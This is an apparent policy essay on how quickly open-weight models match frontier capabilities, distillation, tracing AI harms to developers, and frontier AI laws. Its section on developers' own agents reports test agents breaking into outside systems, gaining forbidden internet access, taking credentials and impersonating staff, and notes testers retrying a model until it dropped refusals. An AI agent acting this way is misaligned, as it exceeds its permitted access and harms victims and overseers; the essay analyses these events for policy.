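AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on these tasks, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI measured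 a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. The simulated networks had no defenders, so they show less about attacks on well-protected companies. AISI also made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, and probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at computer security when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

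Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. With the same correction, Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months would become nearly eight. Tests could also overstate the gap, since outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

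All these lags measure the time since a leading model reached a score that an open-weight model has already matched. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in September 2026. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had replaced it. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368, and the 93-day lag is no guide to how soon an open-weight model will match that score. AISI gives a similar warning about two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in computer security it had seen.

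### The falling cost of catching up

Capabilities also spread because, as methods improve, developers need less training compute to reproduce each one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or about 2.8, each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5 by comparing how training compute affects the length of task that two families of open-weight models can complete.

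Other estimates are nearer 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and concludes that efficiency improves severalfold each year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. The institute wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. For each level of capability, the author lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the falling compute. A weighted average of these lines shows the compute needed falling about 60-fold a year, or halving every two months. The median line shows a fall of about 16-fold a year. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

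The first developer to reach a level of capability often spends more than necessary, and later developers can learn from its work. An estimate of catch-up progress includes these savings, so if it is right, it is the more relevant rate for how fast capabilities spread. In one striking example from Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute.

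There are several reasons to think 60 is too high. Later models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training. They also tend to use more compute per answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. And some of the trend lines start with models such as Grok, which used an unusually large amount of compute. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author replies that three lines without such models still imply gains of 16 to 26 times a year, which supports the median estimate better than the average.

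Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reach today and 20 organisations could afford it. Suppose ten times as many could afford a tenth of that cost, which roughly matches the pattern of company sizes. The table shows the later cost, with the number of organisations that could afford it in brackets.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
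| 3 times | $333 million (60) | $111 million (180) | $37 million (540) |
| 6 times | $167 million (120) | $28 million (720) | $4.6 million (4,300) |
| 16 times | $63 million (320) | $3.9 million (5,100) | $244,000 (82,000) |
| 60 times | $17 million (1,200) | $278,000 (72,000) | $4,600 (4.3 million) |

The bottom right corner extrapolates far beyond anything observed, and an organisation needs skilled engineers and good data as well as money. But the risk becomes large well before the number of organisations reaches millions. If one organisation in a thousand would use the capability recklessly, the chance that at least one of the original 20 would do so is 2 per cent. After three years, the chance that at least one of the organisations with the capability would do so is 42 per cent at the lowest rate and nearly 99 per cent at the next.

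These rates can be compared with the measured lags. If a follower trains with $1/R$ of the compute that the leader used, and efficiency improves $E$ times a year, it will match the leader's model after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln E}$$

years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 25 months if $E$ is 3, 15 months if it is 6, 10 months if it is 16 and 7 months if it is 60. Open-weight developers have mostly needed between three and seven months. Either they use much more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or something helps them catch up faster than general improvements in method would allow.

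### Distillation and released weights

Distillation may help developers with weaker models catch up. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If each answer runs to 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and the stronger model costs $25 per million tokens, a million answers would cost $125,000. The stronger model's developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars learning how to produce them.

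According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people in the industry believe that much of Chinese developers' recent progress came from distillation, although several leading Chinese developers deny it. Closed developers have begun to hide the reasoning their models write before answering, because an imitator can learn more from it than from the answer alone. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against bulk copying. A developer that sells access to its model can make distillation harder, but can't prevent it entirely without turning away customers who have ordinary reasons to ask many questions.

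Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody else needs to train or imitate the model to use it. The number of organisations with the capability could then rise from the 20 in the worked example to millions within a day, even if only one had paid for the training. Open-weight models take roughly four months to follow closed ones. In that time, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would reduce the training cost only from $1 billion to about $690 million. In the short run, the cost of training therefore matters less than whether anyone who can pay it will release the weights.

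Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, it loses all these options when it releases the weights, because every download is a complete copy on someone else's computer. Users may not even have to retrain the model to get past its safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers tried again until it complied. Unlike CFCs, which slowly broke down in the air after factories stopped making them, a model's weights don't decay, and copying them costs almost nothing.

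People value open-weight models for some of the same reasons. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model its systems depend on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

For now, few companies release strong models in this way. The research firm RedMonk classes 51 per cent of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report. But RedMonk found that nearly all the largest and most capable open models came from Chinese companies, with a few American exceptions such as Nvidia and Thinking Machines. Amazon has since joined those American companies with Ergo, a model that was about six months behind the closed frontier in December 2026.

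Some of these companies have become more cautious about releasing weights, though RedMonk thinks their reasons are increasingly commercial. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Alibaba's licence for its largest open-weight model restricts commercial use, which limits honest businesses but has little effect on criminals.

### What keeps the strongest models in few hands

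While older capabilities become cheaper, the leading developers spend more and more on new ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

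This helps to explain why some writers call AI heavily concentrated while others say it has many developers. Both can be right, because the number of organisations that can reach any fixed level of capability keeps growing, while the number that can afford to reach the newest level stays small. A government concerned about a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen, should look at the first number.

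The leaders may not be able to increase their spending this fast for much longer. They have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and once they use most of the supply, their computing can grow only as fast as total production. New capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than either company's spending. If efficiency kept improving at the same pace, followers might then catch up sooner.

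A downloaded model is also useless without the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla calls such a model open but says most people who have it cannot run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

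Anyone can rent a server for a few hours, so hardware seems to limit how many copies of a model someone can run more than whether they can run it at all. At advertised prices, running AISI's long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on a good home computer matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

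Developers can also restrict their strongest models to selected customers. This makes misuse and distillation harder, but it also makes lags harder to measure. If a developer keeps a model private for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after the first model's public release, the true lag is seven months. The developer, and perhaps a government it has told, would have seven months to prepare, while everyone else would have four.

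Chinese developers may also fall further behind because the United States has been restricting their access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases after American officials tightened the rules on renting chips in other Asian countries. It also reports a forecast that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation also becomes harder. Raschka still measured a lag of about three months in December, but models released by then may have finished much of their training before the new rules took effect.

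### The lag as time to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2025 that governments treat the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". She argued that they should use this time to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to stop the capability from spreading, which requires more and more intrusive controls as its cost falls. AISI similarly says that the lag gives defenders with access to closed models some time to prepare. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that watching the frontier shows the state what many more people will soon be able to do.

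On this view, having few frontier developers is useful even if it doesn't last. A government can learn about a new danger from two or three companies and warn everyone else. But the warning helps only those who can act before the capability spreads. If that takes six months, a bank that needs four months to replace a vulnerable system will finish in time, while a hospital that needs 18 months will be exposed for a year.

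Software is probably the most favourable case for this argument, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But a fix can also help attackers, because programmers often publish it before it reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, researchers at Epoch gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Google's Chrome. Software companies can reduce the danger by delivering fixes to users sooner, a change they could make within a few months.

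People disagree about whether open-weight models make defence easier overall. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, the company tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue seems right that a good defence is easy to copy, but someone still has to install it in each hospital.

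A harder objection to relying on the buffer is that some capabilities may have no adequate defence. If someone releases a new pathogen, a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed to billions of people, which takes much longer than distributing a software patch. Better ventilation and stocks of masks would help, but a country can't refit most of its buildings in seven months. Sceptics of this danger point out that making a biological weapon is also much harder in practice than attacking software. The laboratory work may hold attackers back long after the instructions are available, which would give defenders more time, though nobody knows how much. If that time still isn't enough, the lag only postpones the harm, and preventing it depends on every developer that reaches the capability keeping the weights private.

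## Which AI harms can be traced to a developer

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can record everything the model does there. In 2026 several companies used such records to trace break-ins at other organisations to their own AI agents. These cases are the AI harms most like pollution from a factory pipe, because no outside user shared the blame.

### Break-ins by developers' own agents

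The agents were in training or taking tests, mostly of hacking skill, and their developers did not intend them to break into anyone else's systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named itself as the source of the attack on Hugging Face, and it gave fuller dates in a technical report in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers its first three cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the Australian Medicare portal, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates for Google come from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and the limited information on Meta comes from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

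| Developer and target | Break-in | Developer learned | Who found it | Public learned who did it | Days from break-in to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed; OpenAI traced it | 21 July | 10 |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 24 September | 97 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | 30 July | 91–120 |
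| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Irregular, which ran the test | 19 September | 111–141 |
| Meta: one case | Not stated | By late July | Not stated | By 19 September | – |

The ranges are wide because Anthropic and Google named only a month. Anthropic's range is for its earliest case. Muncaster (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

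Each break-in in the table was traced to a single company, which is easier when only a few companies have such agents. The table couldn't include untraced break-ins, so it doesn't show how often tracing fails.

The victims did little to help trace the attacks. Hugging Face is the only one known to have detected an attack by itself, and it announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login details that OpenAI's agents had used, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that an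 investigation would look into why government systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Most of the other cases came to light because Hugging Face had noticed the first one. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. On 27 July it told Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers, and Irregular told Google at the end of the month. OpenAI searched billions of its own old runs and found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the first case, the public might still not know about any of them. Having few developers helped, since they could search their records within weeks of a single warning.

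The delays have two parts, the time a developer took to find out and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. Three days later it told the organisations it could reach, and three days after that it told the public. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but waited another 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Google told the three companies but saw no need to tell the public, because its model had stopped and done no damage. The Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins about seven weeks after Google learned of them. By then Google was one of the few leading developers that hadn't disclosed such a lapse, according to *Google is the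 latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

Better monitoring would shorten the first part. The second part is the company's choice, unless a law requires it to report.

Outsiders also depended on the developers for the facts. In its first email about Medicare, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any credentials. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also described activity on the websites of three other Australian bodies and apologised for the incidents and its response.

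Identifying the responsible company also doesn't establish what went wrong inside it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. A team there had seen agents getting forbidden internet access around 26 May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

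Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. Both warnings fall outside that week. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR has since argued that a proper search for causes would require much more. It wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

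A victim who can identify the source of a harm but not its cause would be better off under the strict liability that Weil proposes than under negligence law, which requires the victim to show what the company did wrong. Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue agents, collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports Manifold's finding that only 24 per cent of them included a full account of the root cause, and only 12 per cent the exact model and version. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. That figure leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true delay is probably longer.

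Even when there are few companies, several may share the fault. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic says it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible but wouldn't settle who owes the victims money. Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's model broke out. When an industry has few producers, they may share a supplier whose mistake can affect them all.

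### When a user misuses a model

A criminal who uses a model shares responsibility with its developer, and perhaps with whoever left the victim's system unprotected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. It could do this because every request went through its servers.

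The records showed who had used Claude, but they can't show how much of the harm would have happened without it. Suppose an attack succeeds with a chance $p_0$ if the attacker has no model and $p_1$ if he has one. Of the successful attacks that used a model, the share that would otherwise have failed is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a model raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 15 per cent, a third of the attacks that occur are attributable to the model. A court that requires victims to show that the model more likely than not made the difference would reject every claim. If the model raises the chance to 25 per cent, the share is 60 per cent, and the developer could have to pay for all of the attacks. Some American courts have reasoned like this about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. Making developers pay in proportion to the share would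 avoid this jump from no liability to full liability, but someone would still have to estimate $p_0$, the chance of an attack without the model.

As models spread, each developer can more plausibly say that it made no difference. If five companies offer models that are equally useful to a criminal, one who used any of them could have used the other four instead, so $p_0$ is almost equal to $p_1$ for each company. Each company's share of the harm is then close to zero, although the five together may have caused all of it. If one of the five models is open-weight, the other companies can make this argument even after they have all agreed to block such requests.

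Tracing is much easier when a developer serves the model itself. The developer may know the customer's name, payment details and location, and can compare the time of an attack with its records. Criminals can avoid being identified by using stolen accounts, and some business contracts stop the developer from keeping records. An investigation may also lead to a company other than the developer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff. The agents came from an evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs, so identifying the underlying model's developer wouldn't have explained why they were there.

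A downloaded model sends no usage data to its developer. Police might find a copy on a suspect's computer, but text or code seldom proves which model produced it, and several people may have retrained the model since its release. Companies that run models for their users can look for misuse and publish what they find, so lists of known misuse will tend to make those models look worse than downloaded ones.

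In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that had harmed their daughters decades later. A daughter usually couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken, so the court let her recover damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market share. This was reasonably fair because the pills were all made to the same formula. The approach would suit AI less well because models differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and download counts are weak evidence of how many people use a model or for what.

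Harm from a downloaded model is hard to trace, but the model's release is easy to trace because a named company publishes the weights on a known day, usually with an announcement. A government will rarely be able to follow what happens to the copies, so if it wants to regulate this risk at its source, it can make rules about the release.

### Harms that no single developer causes

Some harms would remain hard to assign to a developer even with perfect records. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, such as a part that failed or a person with bad intentions. They proposed a third kind, structural risk, in which technology changes people's circumstances so that reasonable choices become dangerous.

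Better sensors and AI might let a country find its rival's missile submarines, which are now very hard to locate. The rival would fear losing its ability to retaliate, and might put its missiles on higher alert or fire them early in a crisis, even though the AI had worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the railways before the First World War. Some historians think railway mobilisation timetables hurried governments into fighting.

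Rules on AI companies would do little about the submarines, because armies decide what to build and can hire their own engineers. The governments concerned would need an arms control agreement. The race between AI developers is also a structural cause of risk, but a rule that binds all of them could address it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a highly capable system escaping human control. With an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken a society and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that the society could once have survived, such as a cyberattack on its power grids, causes a permanent collapse. Investigators might find out who attacked the grids, but that would explain only the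 last step in the collapse.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to divide up the blame. Suppose a society with resilience $r$ has a chance of $e^{-r}$ of collapsing in a given year. At a resilience of 7, the chance is 0.09 per cent. If ten developers each release a product that lowers resilience by 0.4, resilience falls to 3 and the chance rises to 5 per cent. The first product adds less than 0.05 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.6, although each lowers resilience by the same amount. If any one developer then withdrew its product, the risk would fall by about a third. By that measure, the ten developers' shares of responsibility add up to more than three times the total risk. In the example of five interchangeable models, the same measure made every share close to zero.

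A regulator could still set standards for the products, such as requiring labels on machine-made video. This would slow the damage without anyone having to work out each developer's share of it. But nobody can measure a society's resilience the way they can measure nitrogen in a lake, so a regulator wouldn't know how strict to make the standards and couldn't set an ambient tax.

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over economies and governments without any shock. They argue that these institutions serve people's interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper replacement for human work and judgement, those who run these institutions have less reason to care what most people want. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely,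 because companies with more money and fewer workers can shape laws and the public debate about them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live off oil, whose governments can neglect their citizens.

In an invented example, a government raises $700 billion from taxes on wages and $300 billion from taxes on profits. If AI shifts half of the wage revenue to profits, a general strike threatens 35 per cent of the government's income instead of 70. A firm that replaces 100 workers in a country of 100 million workers causes a millionth of the effect of replacing every worker, and keeps all the savings. No firm has a reason to hold back, so workers' loss of leverage is much more like climate change than a nuclear accident.

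Most firms would get their AI from a few developers, so governments could regulate upstream, perhaps by taxing the use of models. But the same model can help a nurse or replace her, so the tax would slow both uses, and firms could avoid it by running a downloaded model. Because the harm depends on what the customer does with the model, much as nitrogen oxide emissions depend on the engine that burns the fuel, governments would probably have to act through labour law, taxes on capital and limits on which decisions officials may delegate to machines.

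Developers could still help measure the change. In February 2025 Anthropic began publishing an index of the tasks people give to Claude. It classed 57 per cent of the first sample as helping a person with a task and 43 per cent as doing the task for them. Similar figures from a few large developers would show much of what millions of customers use AI for, but not how people use open-weight models they run themselves.

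One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, people will still own the companies and elect the governments, and can stop whenever they dislike where AI is taking them. On this view the danger is that power will pass to a few people, who could at least be identified. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms and states that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't. This competitive pressure is real, but countries have resisted similar pressure before, as when they banned child labour, although their economies still needed the voters who demanded the ban.

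### Resilience as an alternative to control at the source

If many harms can't be traced to a developer, or can't be stopped at the developer, a government could focus on withstanding them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a strong version of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. This would give societies time to adapt.

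Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse, because it lacks the context. An email asking an employee to open an invoice may come from a supplier or a fraudster, and a model that drafts it can't distinguish the two. The company that receives the email can check the sender and scan the attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies. They think this would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on companies whose failures would affect the whole society. The break-ins linked to Irregular give some support to that last worry.

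*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) describes how a society could adapt by intervening at each step of a harm, from the use of a model, through the first damage, to the wider effects. A society can discourage the harmful use, defend against it, or limit the consequences. To counter election fraud, for example, it could punish people who make fake videos of candidates, teach voters to be suspicious of such videos, and keep paper ballots so that officials can recount a disputed result.

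The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose the law deters 40 per cent of attackers, defences stop 70 per cent of the remaining attacks, and good backups halve the damage from those that succeed. The damage falls to $0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.5$, or 9 per cent of what it would have been. A filter that makes half of attackers give up would halve the damage if they all used served models. If half of them used downloaded models without the filter, the damage would fall by only a quarter. In practice the defences would be less independent than this calculation assumes, since a hospital with old software probably also has poor backups.

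Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to rules on developers, which they expect to become less effective as more people can build or obtain capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on adaptation much more heavily, so most of the objections apply to them.

The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for the argument that AI spreads slowly. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the one that entered the Medicare portal, were experimental systems that OpenAI never meant to release. They harmed outsiders before there was any product to adapt to, and only OpenAI, or someone with authority over it, could have acted earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack, and that Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, which ordinary security should have blocked. But if two of Anthropic's victims and an Australian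 government agency did not notice the break-ins, such security is still far from universal.

Societies also usually become resilient by learning from failures. Banks improved their defences against fraud after suffering many frauds, which the banking system survived. This can't work for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, such as the release of a deadly new pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that catastrophic risks deserve attention, but they doubt that restricting models reliably prevents them. For the most dangerous capabilities, the disagreement is largely about whether delaying misuse by several months justifies a restriction.

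Resilience also changes who pays. If a developer could prevent an attack with a $10 million safeguard, and 10,000 hospitals could prevent it by spending $50,000 each, or $500 million in total, the developer would still prefer the second option because the hospitals pay for it. Economists generally advise placing a duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which here is the developer. Once someone can download an equally capable model without the safeguard, the developer's $10 million no longer protects the hospitals, and the hospitals have to spend the $500 million anyway. A government could make developers contribute to the hospitals' costs, as nuclear plant owners contribute after an accident, but it would have to decide each company's share without knowing whose model the attackers will use.

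## Laws that target a few AI developers and chip suppliers

Several governments now require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A legislature writing such a law must choose a regulatory trigger, the property that brings someone under the rule. The trigger can be a property of the model, the company that built it, or the way someone uses it. This choice largely determines whether the law covers ten companies or millions.

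### Triggers based on use, model or company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies. As an example of a rule triggered by how AI is used, they cite HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025. The bill would have required companies to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment whenever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or an important service. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

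A use trigger can therefore burden a huge number of businesses, most of which pose no unusual danger. These businesses are also poorly equipped to prevent some of the risks from frontier models. For example, if a model has learned to deceive people during training, a company that rents it will have trouble finding out.

SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024, used a model trigger that would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It does better on many tasks when given more time to reason, so its ability depends partly on computing done after training, which the threshold did not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below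 the threshold.

It is also unclear what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the main training run, $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning, in which it rewards the model for good answers, and $1 \times 10^{25}$ to have another model write practice examples. The total is $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ with the examples and $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ without them, so the developer's legal duties depend on whether the examples count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about failed runs and about models that keep learning after release. Two states could easily answer these questions differently.

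A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities. But a company could then avoid the law by not testing for those abilities, and governments currently rely on companies to do the testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, regulating companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A rule for the company can cover its protection of trade secrets, its vetting of employees and its use of unreleased models, none of which depends on how much computing went into one model. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to disregard such arrangements, and the split would be easy to spot among so few companies.

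Their trigger is also hard to define. The sample text covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and lawyers could dispute that phrase as much as they could dispute FLOP. A company like Google would also have to separate this research from its other AI work.

The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what a state department should consider when it reviews the law's definitions. Ideally, developers know before training whether the law covers them, the test is simple, and outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does reasonably well on the first and third, since developers plan large training runs in advance and often rent the chips from a supplier that can count them. It also covers a new company with billions from investors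 but hardly any revenue.

A threshold doesn't have to measure danger accurately if crossing it only requires a company to test its model and publish the results. If the threshold is too low, some harmless companies will write unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, but a legislature can reduce that risk by letting a regulator add models below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that nobody has found a model property that is a better proxy for danger.

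### The laws in December 2026

The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI. The company counts in the table are rough estimates. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. The European figure is a guess based on the roughly 30 models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP that Epoch AI had found by June 2025, many of which came from the same companies.

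| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP, or the Commission's decision | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 10–20 |
| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | 5–10 |
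| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same framework and model reports; register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 | 5–10 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to California, plus independent audits | – | January 2027 | 5–10 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers | Sets standards for auditors that developers may choose to hire | None for going without an audit | In stages from September 2026 | None compelled |

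Under California's SB 813, an audit can help a company limit its liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A companion law requires auditors to register from 2029. Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up parts of both laws and has raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside frontier companies. This would be affordable for ten developers, as resident inspectors already are for 55 nuclear sites.

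California and New York combine a model trigger with a company trigger, but they apply most duties only to a company's models above the compute threshold. California encourages, but does not require, a covered company to report a serious incident with a small, highly capable model. New York's original bill would have partly closed this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text from the New York State Senate omits this provision.

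The thresholds also exclude some of the models that spread capabilities fastest. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 is below both the American and European thresholds, though the European Commission could still subject it to the rules for models above the European one.

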